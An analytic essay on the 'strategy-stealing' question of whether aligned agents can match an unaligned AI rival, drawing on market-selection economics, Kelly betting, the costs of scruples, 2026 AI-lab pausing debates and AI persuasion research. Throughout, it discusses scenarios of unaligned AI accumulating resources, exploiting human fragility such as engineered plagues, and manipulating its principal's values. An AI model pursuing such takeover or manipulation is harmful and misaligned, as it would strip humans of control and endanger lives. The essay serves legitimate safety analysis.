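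Suppose such an AI starts with 1% of all resources and invests all of it in future influence, while humans start with 99% and invest a tenth of it. Humans then invest 9.9% of all resources to the AI's 1%, so the AI's share of the total invested is 1/10.9, or about 9%.

Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage. He suggests looking only at the part of people's preferences that concerns the long term, so that someone who cares little about the distant future counts for less. Once the humans have set aside their tenth, they can use it just as the AI uses its 1%, so the copying argument applies to the resources still in the contest. The AI's share jumps from 1% to 9% and stays there. The humans also benefit from the other nine-tenths, which they spend on things they want.

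### Regret and broken resolutions

In a comment on Christiano's post, Wei Dai called this answer "too glib". People might conclude on reflection that they should have given the long term far more weight. If the humans had invested half of their resources instead of a tenth, the AI would have ended up with 2% of the future instead of 9%. Losing 7% of the future is a large loss even if it happens only once, and these humans would regret the spending that caused it.

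Christiano replied that he does worry about people who don't understand or care about the long-term future, and about AI giving them new ways to ruin it. He was particularly concerned that people might hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. This is worse than opting out, because it adds to the rival's side. When the humans spend 89.1 on living well, that money leaves the contest. If they give 10 of it to AI systems with the rival's goals, the rival's side has 11 against the humans' 9.9, or 53% of the resources in the contest.

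Wei Dai also pointed out that the loss may recur if people's values are inconsistent over time. Many people would rather have £100 today than £110 next year, but would rather have £110 in eleven years than £100 in ten. They plan to be patient later, then change their minds when the time comes. Suppose the humans spend nine-tenths of their resources this year and intend to save the rest. Next year they again favour the present and spend nine-tenths of what is left. Ignoring returns on investment, they go from 99 to 9.9 to 0.99, and after two years the AI has more than they do. Christiano's answer therefore works only if people keep to the division they made, perhaps by putting their savings where they cannot easily reach them.

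It also matters whether people split their wealth between spending and investment once or split their income every year. Suppose everyone earns a 5% return. The AI reinvests all of it, while the humans reinvest a tenth and spend the rest. The AI's wealth grows by 5% a year and the humans' by 0.5%, so the AI catches up after about 105 years and keeps pulling further ahead.

### Who survives in a market

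Economists who study market selection ask a similar question: who ends up with the wealth when traders with different habits compete for a long time? *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) traces the debate to arguments about firms. Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that the firms that survive are those that make profits, whatever reasoning or luck led to them. Milton Friedman used a similar argument in 1953 to defend the assumption that firms maximise profits, since those that didn't would tend to lose resources.

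Alchian added that a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors. In a race, the fastest runner wins "even if all the competitors loaf". Likewise, humans who save little lose no share to a rival that saves equally little.

Later work found that serving a firm's owners can conflict with the firm's survival. Dutta and Radner studied firms that maximise the expected value of the dividends they pay. Such a firm keeps only a limited reserve, because its owners would rather have the money. Eventually a run of losses exceeds that reserve and the firm goes bankrupt. Good agents who spend everything above a fixed reserve on present enjoyment face the same danger.

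Blume and Easley (1992) studied traders who each save a fixed fraction of their wealth and spread it over bets on what will happen. If exactly one trader both saves at least as large a fraction as anyone else and bets in proportion to the true probabilities, she eventually owns everything. But if nobody bets this way, the traders with the most accurate predictions don't necessarily win. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let traders choose how much to save and found that, among equally patient traders, those with the most accurate predictions do win.

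In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) proved the most general result, that patience and beliefs alone determine who survives in any Pareto-efficient allocation. The result covers competitive economies with complete markets, where people can trade claims on every possible future event. It assumes that the total amount available to consume stays within fixed bounds and that nobody would willingly let their own consumption fall to nothing.

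Patience here means a discount factor, the weight an agent gives to a benefit next year compared with the same benefit now. In Blume and Easley (2008), *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, the result takes a simple form for a world in which the same odds apply independently in every period. Each trader has a survival index:

log β − Σ p log(p/q)

In this formula β is the trader's discount factor, *p* is the true probability of each event and *q* is the probability the trader gives it. The sum measures how wrong her beliefs are and is zero if they are correct. A trader's consumption falls towards zero with probability 1 if any other trader has a higher index. Receiving new income in every period does not prevent this, because complete markets let her sell that income in advance.

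The index does not include attitude to risk. If a cautious trader and a bold one are equally patient and agree on the odds, they can trade risks at prices that suit both, and neither drives the other out of the market.

Because the outcome is efficient, an impatient trader's decline is purely a loss of share, like the caring state's after the arms treaty. She got to consume more early on, which is what she wanted.

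### A difference of one percentage point

Suppose that we and a rival have the same beliefs and logarithmic utility, which means that each doubling of consumption is worth the same amount. Our discount factor is 0.97 and the rival's is 0.98. With these preferences, we spend 3% of our wealth each year and the rival spends 2%. We both earn the same return on the rest, so the ratio of the rival's wealth to ours grows by a factor of 0.98/0.97 every year.

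If the rival starts with 1% and we have 99%, its share is 2.7% after 100 years, 7% after 200 and 18% after 300. The shares become equal when (0.98/0.97)<sup>t</sup> = 99, which takes about 448 years. After another 448 years, the rival has 99%.

Patience and good judgement can each make up for some lack of the other, as Blume and Easley (2006) show in *The Market Organism*. Suppose we and the rival also bet each year on a coin that we know is fair, but the rival thinks it lands heads 55% of the time. This mistake lowers the rival's growth by about 0.5 percentage points a year, while its greater patience raises it by about 1.0, so it still overtakes us, but now needs nearly 880 years. If the rival thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the mistake lowers its growth by 2.0 points a year, and its share shrinks towards zero instead of ours.

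Open-mindedness can be a handicap in a market. Blume and Easley studied traders who learn from evidence in the standard Bayesian way and whose initial hypotheses include the truth. They found that the market favours traders who start with fewer hypotheses, because those who start with more take longer to learn which one is right and lose wealth in the meantime. Traders with fewer hypotheses lose this advantage if none of their hypotheses is true.

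### A patient fund

A coalition doesn't need all its members to be patient. Suppose the good agents put a tenth of their wealth, 9.9, into a fund that spends only 2% a year, as the rival does. The other 89.1 stays with people who spend 3%. Their wealth shrinks relative to the rival's, but the fund's does not. In the long run almost everything belongs to the fund or the rival, in the ratio of 9.9 to 1, and the rival has about 9%. This is the same figure as in the example of the humans who invest a tenth. The fund has turned a compounding loss back into a one-time loss, and its size sets how large the loss is:

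| Part of good agents' wealth in the fund | Rival's share after 448 years | Rival's share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 34% | 50% |
| 10% | 8.5% | 9% |
| 50% | 2% | 2% |
| All | 1% | 1% |

The table also shows why it is better to start early. A fund of 1%, though small, saves half of the future if the good agents set it up early. If they wait 448 years, the fund will be only a hundredth of the rival's size, and it will stay at that ratio instead of matching the rival.

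The economist Philip Trammell has studied a similar division of labour in philanthropy. In simple models where donors support the same cause but differ in patience, the impatient ones fund the early work while the patient ones save and take over later. If this carries over, nobody has to order members of the coalition to save, provided some already care enough about the long run. The values that survive will then be those of the patient members, which may differ from those of the coalition as a whole. A coalition that wants its savings to reflect everyone's values has to write this into the fund's rules.

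The fund also has to last. If there is a 1% chance each year that someone seizes it or diverts it to other purposes, its chance of surviving 448 years is about 1.1%. Its expected wealth then falls behind the rival's about as fast as if its managers had been as impatient as everyone else. Splitting the money among several funds in different places would make a total loss less likely, but would not change the expected wealth. The fund's advantage therefore depends on keeping such losses at least as rare as the rival's.

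The less the rival spends, the harder it is for the fund to match its patience. If the rival spends nothing until the contest is over, the fund would also have to spend nothing until then to keep its share. Taxing savings could slow such a rival, but this would restrict the competition rather than win it.

To find out whether impatience is a problem in a particular contest, we should compare the rival's rate of spending and loss with that of the most patient good agents who hold a meaningful amount of wealth. We can use the average good agent's rate to estimate how much share is at risk in the near term, but not to predict how the contest ends.

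### Where the market result fails

The more patient side can lose in a growing economy. Blume and Easley's index assumes that total consumption stays within fixed bounds, but when consumption grows, the outcome also depends on how quickly each side's wants become satisfied. Suppose consumption grows by 2% a year. If doubling our consumption makes an extra pound worth only a quarter as much to us, a pound next year is worth about 4% less to us because we will be richer. If doubling the rival's consumption only halves the value of an extra pound to it, the reduction is about 2%. Suppose also that we are more patient, with a discount factor of 0.98 against the rival's 0.97. In total, we discount next year by about 6% and the rival by about 5%, so the rival wins in the long run.

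Economists often call this trait risk aversion, but Blume and Easley point out that the same calculation applies when there is no risk. It depends on how willing an agent is to postpone consumption until it is richer. Good values differ greatly on this. A family that wants a comfortable life has little use for a second fortune, while a utilitarian who can always create more happy lives may value it as much as the first. In a growing economy, the family is at a disadvantage against both the utilitarian and the paperclip-maximiser.

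In *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, Yan (2008) found a similar effect in a model where some investors are wrong about how fast the economy grows. If everyone has the same preferences, these investors eventually lose out, but with realistic numbers this takes an extremely long time. If preferences differ even slightly, an investor whose beliefs stay badly wrong can come to dominate. The slowness also matters for the contest over the future. If some event fixed everyone's shares 50 years into the 448-year example, the rival would have only 1.7%, and a small difference in patience would hardly have mattered.

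A different problem arises when markets are incomplete, so that people cannot bet on everything that matters. Blume and Easley give an example with two equally patient traders who buy the same asset. The asset doubles their money. One trader knows this, but the other believes it will triple his. Given their preferences, the optimist saves more because he expects a higher return, and by the tenth period the trader who was right has only 2.5% of their combined wealth. The market gives her no way to bet against his forecast. If it did, she would win his money, and his share of the wealth would shrink towards zero.

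Tarek Coury and a co-author found that, however patient the traders are, incomplete markets favour a range of beliefs, some of which never come to agree with the truth. Blume and Easley also describe a model by Beker and Chattopadhyay in which a patient trader with correct beliefs loses everything, so neither patience nor accuracy guarantees survival when markets are incomplete.

The contest over the long-run future is much more like an incomplete market than a complete one. Nobody today can buy insurance that pays out if a particular AI system controls most resources in 300 years. A rival that greatly overestimates what influence will bring it might therefore save more than a realistic agent, and gain from its mistake. The theorem still gives good reason to expect a lasting difference in patience to matter, but it is not enough on its own to predict who will win.

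### Expected wealth and likely wealth

Attitudes to risk matter much more when an agent is willing to risk everything, which the theorem rules out. Suppose an investment has a 60% chance of doubling whatever an agent puts in, and otherwise loses all of it. The agent can invest ten times in a row, each time putting in as much of its wealth as it likes.

Investing everything each time gives the highest expected wealth. Each round multiplies expected wealth by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so after ten rounds it is 1.2<sup>10</sup>, or 6.2 times the starting amount. But the agent has anything left only if it wins all ten rounds, and the chance of this is 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or 0.6%. If it does win them all, it has 1,024 times what it started with.

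Now suppose the agent invests 20% of its wealth each time. A win multiplies its wealth by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8. After ten rounds, its expected wealth is only 1.48 times what it started with. The most likely result is six wins and four losses, which leaves it with 1.22 times its starting wealth, and it can never lose everything. Over many rounds, its wealth typically grows by about 2% per round. This is the highest steady growth rate possible with these odds, and gamblers call the policy that achieves it the Kelly rule. Blume and Easley note that Leo Breiman showed in 1961 that a policy of this kind, which maximises the expected logarithm of returns, gives the best chance of long-run survival.

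Whether a rival gains an advantage on average by staking everything depends on whether the agents are competing for wealth or for a share of the total. Suppose the rival starts with 1 and stakes it all each time, while everyone else has 99 and keeps it. After five rounds, the rival has a 7.8% chance of holding 32 out of a total of 131, so its expected share has risen from 1% to 1.9%. After ten rounds, it has a 0.6% chance of holding 1,024 out of 1,123. Its expected share is now about 0.55%, less than it started with, although its expected wealth is 6.2 times as high. A share cannot exceed 100%, so even if the rival wins every round, most of its fortune adds little to its share.

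If the total at stake in the long-run future is nearly fixed, as Christiano believes, shares matter and expected wealth is misleading. A small rival then gains from bold bets for a while, but if it always stakes everything, it will eventually lose everything. Bold play is more dangerous when many small rivals try it. If 100 of them had 0.01 each, there would be a 45% chance that at least one won ten times in a row, and a single winner would hold 10.24 against the others' 99.

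Copying the rival's bets would protect the good agents' expected share but might leave them with nothing. If 99 groups of good agents and the rival each staked everything on separate investments ten times, there would be a 55% chance that all 100 lost everything.

The good agents can do much better if the groups share their winnings after each round. Each group's result depends on luck, but the average over 99 separate investments is fairly predictable, so the coalition's total grows by about 20% per round. After ten rounds it typically has about six times what it started with. A rival can do the same if it can split its money among enough separate projects, but if each project has a minimum size, this is harder for a rival with less money. Sharing doesn't help if all the investments depend on the same uncertain fact, because then they all fail together.

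The groups have to share as they go along. Some economists have argued that reckless traders can survive as a group even if each is likely to fail, because a few will be very lucky. Blume and Easley reject this argument for any fixed number of traders. With 99 groups that never share, the expected number with any money left falls below one after nine rounds. A larger number of groups would last longer, but they would all fail given enough rounds.

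A good agent who values every extra share of the future equally should maximise its expected share. Expected share is also the measure to use when testing the strategy-stealing assumption, since Taylor's theorem guarantees a majority its share only on average. A good agent who thinks the first tenth of the future matters much more than the last tenth, because it would be enough to keep humanity and much of what it values alive, should accept a smaller expected share to make that first tenth safe.

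Even agents of the first kind have reason to be careful, because they may have the odds wrong. If the investment succeeded only half the time, staking everything each round would not raise expected wealth, and the chance of having anything left after ten rounds would be about 0.1%. An agent who invested 20% of their wealth each round would be down about 18% after five wins and five losses, and could learn from the results and stop.

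## Means that good agents refuse, and time they take to think

Good agents that save as much as a rival and judge risks equally well may still fall behind because they reject some plans or take time to think. Some hold deontological constraints, which are rules against acts such as lying or killing, even when those acts would bring better results. Carlsmith lists such rules among the ways the strategy-stealing assumption can fail, since a paperclip-maximiser may be willing to lie, cheat and steal. Agents without such rules may still reject a plan because the plan itself causes suffering. Others lose time asking whether what they are doing is wrong. These disadvantages have different remedies, so it helps to estimate them separately.

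### What a rule against cheating costs

An agent that follows a rule gives up the difference in payoff between the best plan that breaks the rule and the best plan that keeps it. This loss is usually smaller than what the forbidden act would bring in, because customers sometimes catch a cheat, and an honest agent can put its effort into something else.

Suppose a merchant can gain 20 by cheating a customer whose future business is worth 50 to him. If the customer has a 50% chance of finding out, cheating gains him 20 but loses him 25 on average, so honesty costs him nothing. If the chance is only 10%, the average loss is 5, so honesty costs him 15. Estimating how much a scruple disadvantages someone in a real contest requires the same information: what the act would gain, how likely others are to discover it, and what they could then do about it.

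A rival has good reason to deal honestly while it depends on partners, but that reason disappears once nobody can punish it for betrayal. The contest over the long-run future could reach that point, so a rival's long record of honest dealing is weak evidence of how it will behave at the end.

Trustworthiness wins allies if partners can tell in advance who would refuse to cheat even when they would gain by it. Partners can give such an agent things they would never give to someone who is honest only when it is useful, such as their secrets or control of a joint fund. A rival can win the same trust only by binding itself to the same rule, and then neither side has an advantage. But if partners cannot tell the two apart, the rival gets their trust and can still betray them.

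Hiring at AI companies is a small example. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. Amodei says he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, the scruple first attracts talent and then spreads to competitors, after which it no longer gives the company an advantage or a disadvantage. But this is an executive's account of his own company, and Mowshowitz points out that applicants may praise the practice to seem a good fit.

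How much a rule disadvantages an agent also depends on what the rule forbids and who enforces it. A ban on killing that allows self-defence is far less of a disadvantage against an attacker than pacifism is. Refusing to steal is only a slight disadvantage where the police catch most thieves.

Carlsmith thinks the worry doesn't depend entirely on picking a rival that lacks the good agent's scruple. If agents must be very ruthless to pursue any goal effectively, those whose values rule out ruthlessness will struggle against many different rivals.

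### When the method itself does harm

Even a strict utilitarian, who rules out no action in itself, may be unable to use a rival's strategy. Carlsmith worries that the most competitive strategy might involve a lot of suffering, exploitation or tyranny, which good agents want to prevent and a rival may not care about.

Suppose that copying such a strategy would win good agents an extra 9% of the future, which they value at 9, but would cause harm that they count as a loss of 5. They should copy it, for a net gain of 4. If the harm were 12, they should refuse and give up the 9. In either case, they are worse off than if they had a harmless version of the strategy, by the harm or the forgone gain, whichever is smaller. When they copy it, they keep their share of influence, so the strategy-stealing assumption holds, but the harm still makes the future worse. Anyone who tests the assumption therefore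 has to count the harm the strategies cause as well as the final shares.

Wei Dai gave an extreme example in a comment on Christiano's post: the best way for an unaligned AI to gain resources might be to run many computations that suffer. He added that the AI might include such computations deliberately, so that good agents could not copy its strategy. Christiano replied that he was not sure whether this was possible.

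His doubt is well founded. In his account, good agents search for their own plan, and a rival that adds suffering to its plan doesn't affect the other plans they could find. If the suffering contributes nothing, they can also leave it out. The trick might work against agents who can't search equally well and have only the rival's finished design to work from. They would have to identify which parts suffer and replace them, which is difficult because nobody understands consciousness well enough to say which computations are conscious.

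Wei Dai's first suggestion is more worrying than his second, because if suffering made the work more efficient, good agents could not remove it without losing some efficiency.

That loss is the difference in cost between the cheapest method and the cheapest method that avoids the harm. Suppose a farmer who refuses to cage his hens spends £12 producing eggs that a competitor produces for £10. If buyers look only at the price, he will lose the market. He can compete if enough buyers will pay the extra £2, if the law bans cages, or if somebody invents a humane way to produce the eggs for £10.

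### The record of political systems

States have tried exploitation and tyranny many times, so history provides some evidence about whether these methods win. If scruples make states less powerful, we might expect democracies, which have to respect their citizens' rights to some extent, to lose more wars than dictatorships and to grow more slowly.

Dan Reiter and Allan Stam studied wars between 1816 and 1987 in *Democracies at War* (2002). Democracies won 93% of the wars they started and 63% of those in which they were attacked, while dictatorships won 60% and 34%. The 93% figure comes from only 15 wars. Reiter and Stam offered two explanations: leaders who have to face voters avoid starting wars they might lose, and soldiers from democracies fight with more initiative. Under the first explanation, democracies win more often because they choose their wars well, not because they are stronger.

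Michael Desch argued in *Democracy and Victory* (2002) that many of the wars were not a fair test, because the democracy was much stronger than its opponent or had dictatorships fighting on its side. Alexander Downes reanalysed the data in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?* (2009). When he included wars that ended in a draw and separated states that joined a war later from those that were in it at the start, democracies were no longer significantly more likely to win. He also described how President Johnson escalated the war in Vietnam despite serious doubts about winning, partly because he feared that backing down would hurt him politically. This is the opposite of what Reiter and Stam's first explanation predicts.

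The best-known study of democracy's effect on growth is *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), by Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu and colleagues, which used data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. Countries often become democratic after an economic slump and might have recovered anyway, so the researchers controlled for each country's recent income. They found that becoming a democracy raises income per person by about 20% over 25 years, or roughly 0.7% a year.

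Other economists disagree about whether this deals with the slumps properly. In *Democracy Does Not Cause Growth* (2016), Julia Ruiz Pozuelo, Amy Slipowitz and Guillermo Vuletin challenged an earlier version of the finding. They asked 165 experts why countries had become democratic and set aside those where economic turmoil was the reason. In the remaining cases, they found no sign that democracy caused growth. But when Shuowen Chen, Victor Chernozhukov and Iván Fernández-Val corrected a statistical bias in the methods Acemoglu and his colleagues had used, the estimated effect grew. Official statistics may also exaggerate growth in dictatorships. Luis Martínez (2022) compared reported growth with satellite images of lights at night and estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%.

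These studies give little support to the idea that democracy makes states weak. At worst, democracy seems to make no clear difference to victory or growth. But this is only an indirect test of scruples, because democracies don't always fight with more restraint. In *Targeting Civilians in War* (2008), Downes found that democracies have been at least as willing as other states to attack civilians in long wars of attrition.

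The studies also compare averages, whereas a contest may depend on the strongest rival. A hundred badly run dictatorships would lower the average for dictatorship without making a well-run one any less dangerous. Carlsmith makes a related point about using the success of liberal arrangements over the past century as evidence that they are the most competitive. He calls this evidence "a little underpowered" as a study of all possible political strategies, since there may be more competitive ones that nobody has tried.

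Some of the advantages that freedom gives a state may also depend on the state needing people. Soldiers who fight with initiative are no help against a government with an army of machines. If AI systems do most of the work and fighting, a tyrant will have less reason to keep people willing to do either, and twentieth-century data will be a poor guide to how well he competes.

### How much thinking costs

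A rival may win because it doesn't ask the questions that good agents ask. Carlsmith imagines an agent that pursues a strategy involving a lot of suffering without ever thinking about the suffering. It would be horrified if it did, but because it doesn't stop to think, it moves first.

How much a side loses by delaying depends on how fast resources grow and how often it delays. Suppose two sides start with equal resources that grow by 5% a year. If one side stops for a year to think and its resources don't grow in that year, its share falls from 50% to 48.8% and stays there. If it stops for one year in every ten, its share is 38% after a century. If resources instead double every year, a single one-year pause reduces its share from 50% to 33%.

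In a race where the first to finish takes everything, the lead matters more than the growth rate. A side that is ten months ahead can stop for nine months and still win, but it gets nothing if it stops for eleven.

Much caution is in an agent's own interest, and a sensible rival will take the same precautions. Anyone who builds a reactor, for example, wants to know whether it will explode. If each pause to think uses 5% of an agent's resources but prevents mistakes that would have destroyed 8% on average, the agent that pauses will end up with more than one that doesn't. (A rival willing to destroy everything, including itself, is a different problem.) A good agent's lasting disadvantage comes from the time it spends on questions that don't interest the rival at all, such as whether its computations suffer.

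Good agents can also postpone many questions, such as what a good future would be like, and keep gathering resources while they discuss them, as long as the influence they gather is flexible. Some events, such as an early launch of space probes, could force them to decide sooner. They cannot postpone questions about the methods they are using now, because by the time they have an answer they will already have done any harm those methods cause.

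If the hasty rival would regret what it is doing, good agents may not need to outcompete it. Its haste is a mistake by its own standards, so showing it the suffering it causes might be enough to make it stop. This won't work on a paperclip-maximiser, which doesn't care about suffering.

### A pause that depends on a lead

Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to pausing development and deployment on its own if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

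Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes the commitment to delay depend on competitors. It applies to highly capable models, roughly those that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one. Anthropic will delay such a model in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
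- It has strong evidence that all its competitors at this level can make such an argument. It will then wait until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs.

Neither commitment applies if a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the field's pace, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do safety research. It added that this had not yet happened. The old commitment was also less firm than it looked. The personal post *responsible scaling policy v3*, by an Anthropic employee, notes that the company had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

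This is strategy-stealing in practice. A cautious company keeps its share by moving as fast as a careless one, and pays for this by taking more risk. An invented example shows how much of that cost an agreement could remove. Two labs compete for a prize worth 100, and a catastrophe would leave both with nothing:

| What the labs do | Chance of catastrophe | Cautious lab expects | Rival expects |
|---|---|---|---|
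| Both slow down | 5% | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| Both race | 20% | 40 | 40 |
| Only the rival races | 15% | 25.5 | 59.5 |

If the rival will race anyway, the cautious lab does better by racing too, because it gets 40 instead of 25.5. But both labs would prefer to slow down together, which would still leave the cautious lab with half the prize. By the two-part test, the 7.5 that each loses by racing is waste, and an agreement they could both trust would prevent it.

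Now suppose the rival thinks there is no risk of catastrophe and wants the prize as soon as possible. It sees nothing to gain from slowing down, so the cautious lab would have to offer it something to agree. Agreement would be worth up to 7.5 to the cautious lab, but whatever it gives would come out of its own share, leaving the less cautious side with a lasting advantage.

### Which kind of race the laboratories are in

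Statements from the AI laboratories and their employees suggest that much of the laboratories' race is waste. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that work on safety could keep up. The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). If they all mean it, they would all prefer a slower race to the current one.

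Their conduct has been more mixed. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September and said this hurt its competitive position. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. It also introduced a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Google, meanwhile, had released four frontier models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk had backed Amodei's call but added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back what they developed.

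Even companies that want to slow down together may struggle to arrange it, because a deal between competitors might count as illegal collusion. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether such a deal would be lawful. A law would avoid this problem, but Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) notes that there was none eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

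Other parties might also lose from such a law. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture" because large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs and small companies cannot. If he is right about the costs, the law would help large laboratories partly at small companies' expense. It would then no longer be an alternative that every party prefers, although it might still be worth having.

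China is the harder case. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian regimes. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind, and Anthropic's six-week delay is about a fifth of that lead. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei saying that American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so the same delay might use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival.

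A delay with every new model sets a developer back much further. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. If two such waits a year each held up American progress by 90 days, China would catch up in little more than a year, provided its laboratories kept up their present speed.

They probably wouldn't. ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work closely, for example by learning from the models American companies release. So about half of that distance is progress that comes from having someone to follow. If the leaders slow down or hold back their models, the followers have less to learn from and slow down as well. ChinaTalk concludes that pacing would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. The estimate depends on guessing how Chinese laboratories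 would do in a situation that has never occurred, so it can't settle the question, but it suggests that subtracting the length of a pause from the lead exaggerates how much of the lead would be lost.

It is also unclear how large a lead is enough. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could safely slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Anthropic's commitment has the same problem. It doesn't quantify a "significant" lead, so a company that never feels far enough ahead will never have to pause.

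This evidence, which consists more of statements than of actions, suggests that most of the pressure between the American laboratories is a negative-sum race. The lasting advantage belongs to any developer, in any country, that would keep racing even if all the others offered to stop. Offering an agreement with reliable inspections would be a good way to identify such a developer. Developers that were racing only because the others were should accept it. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because it could come from distrust of the inspectors rather than a wish to race.

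## Human dependence, persuasion and changing values

A paperclip-maximiser can keep its goal in a file, with copies on every computer it controls. Good agents usually care about particular living people, and many also need those people to tell them what to do. An opponent can exploit this by harming the people or changing their minds. Even without an opponent, people's values shift over time, and everyone eventually dies and leaves their influence to somebody else.

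### People as a weak point

Christiano calls the danger of physical harm to people "human fragility". A plague or a ruined ecosystem would be a disaster for an AI that serves humans, but might not hinder an AI that maximises paperclips. The second AI could therefore gain by causing such a disaster or threatening to.

Human deaths do harm beyond the loss of life. "Do what this person wants" is a short, workable goal for an AI as long as the person is there to ask. If she dies, the AI has to work out from records what she would have wanted, including on questions she never considered. Flexible influence is also worth little to humans unless somebody is alive later to decide how to use it.

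One commenter on his post thought that this kind of weakness could decide the contest. The commenter argued that, with today's technology, a group with as little as 0.25% of the world's resources would have a good chance of wiping out humanity if it wanted to. Humans could destroy the group first, but only if they knew it existed. Copying its strategy would not help them, because a plague that kills only humans would not harm machines.

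Christiano notes that values implemented in machines also rely on complex infrastructure, which could be a greater or lesser liability than our reliance on ecosystems. An AI needs electricity, spare parts and chips, and for now it needs people to supply them. If it killed those people too early, it would soon stop working. Human fragility therefore becomes a greater disadvantage as robots take over maintaining power stations and factories.

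Good agents can also pay to protect people, for example with vaccines, shelters and settlements far apart. Suppose each side has 100 and earns 5% a year, and the good side must spend 2 more than its rival every year on protection. Setting aside 40 at the start would cover this forever, leaving the good side 60 to compete with. Its share falls from 50% to 37.5% and stays there. If the population grew as fast as the economy, the cost would grow too, and the good side would lose share every year.

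As a last resort, Christiano suggests putting people in cold storage and reviving them once the danger is over. He thinks this would work, but that most people would be very unhappy with a world that made it necessary. He is almost certain it won't come to that. People who refuse storage give up some future influence to live now, much as they do when they spend money instead of saving it.

### Two problems of persuasion

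In another of Christiano's examples, an AI's goal is "whatever Paul wants". A rival can turn everything the AI has gathered for Paul to a new purpose by changing what Paul wants, without killing him or breaking into the AI. Paul could protect himself by talking to others only under tightly controlled conditions. Christiano thinks people would accept physical isolation from something dangerous more readily than being cut off from one another, so protecting people from this kind of influence might require greater sacrifices than protecting their bodies.

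An AI could instead follow what Paul would want on reflection and ignore changes of mind that came from manipulation. But Paul presumably wants good arguments to change his mind, so the AI would have to distinguish them from manipulation.

Christiano calls the other problem asymmetric persuasion. It might be easier to convince people of a simple ideology, such as "maximise the complexity of the universe", than of subtler values. People with the simple ideology could then gain influence through persuasion, and nobody else could copy them as successfully. He considers this more important than the danger to Paul because it matters even before anyone has powerful AI.

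He welcomes some changes of mind, since argument and deliberation produced many of his own values. But if a computer searched through every possible argument until it found one that made people want to maximise complexity, he would not conclude that it was probably fine for them to want this.

Stronger persuasion favors one set of values over another only if it works better for that set. Suppose two movements each talk to 1,000 undecided people. If 5% of the conversations succeed, each movement gains 50 supporters. If better technology raises the success rate to 50% for both, each gains 500, and neither has gained on the other. But if one movement succeeds 60% of the time and the other 40%, the first gains 600 and the second 400. Paul is in more danger whenever persuasion becomes stronger, but only the difference in success rates matters to the competition between the movements.

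### How persuasive AI is

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI with expert human persuaders. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated, to measure how much ratings changed without persuasion.

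The strongest human opponents were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the proposals, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points, 4.6 fewer than AI. Professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, raised it by 6.9 points, 5.9 fewer than AI.

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap, but the debaters matched the AI only when it had to keep its messages as short as theirs and reply as slowly. Without this limit, the AI wrote 294 words at a time and replied almost instantly, while the debaters had averaged 54 words and taken about a minute and a half. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims the AI made in each conversation from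 about 37 to 12.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers by 7 pence.

These results show that a side without such an AI would be at a disadvantage in written persuasion. They don't show that some values are easier to promote than others, because the humans and the AI argued for the same proposals. If the AI's advantage comes from writing quickly and including many claims, anyone who can use the same AI can have it too. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers could favour one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

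The effects on opinion also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This suggests a simple way to protect Paul. If he suddenly gives his AI very different instructions, it could wait several months and ask him again before doing anything irreversible. Waiting would be less effective against a rival that talked to him every week, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations make the effect last.

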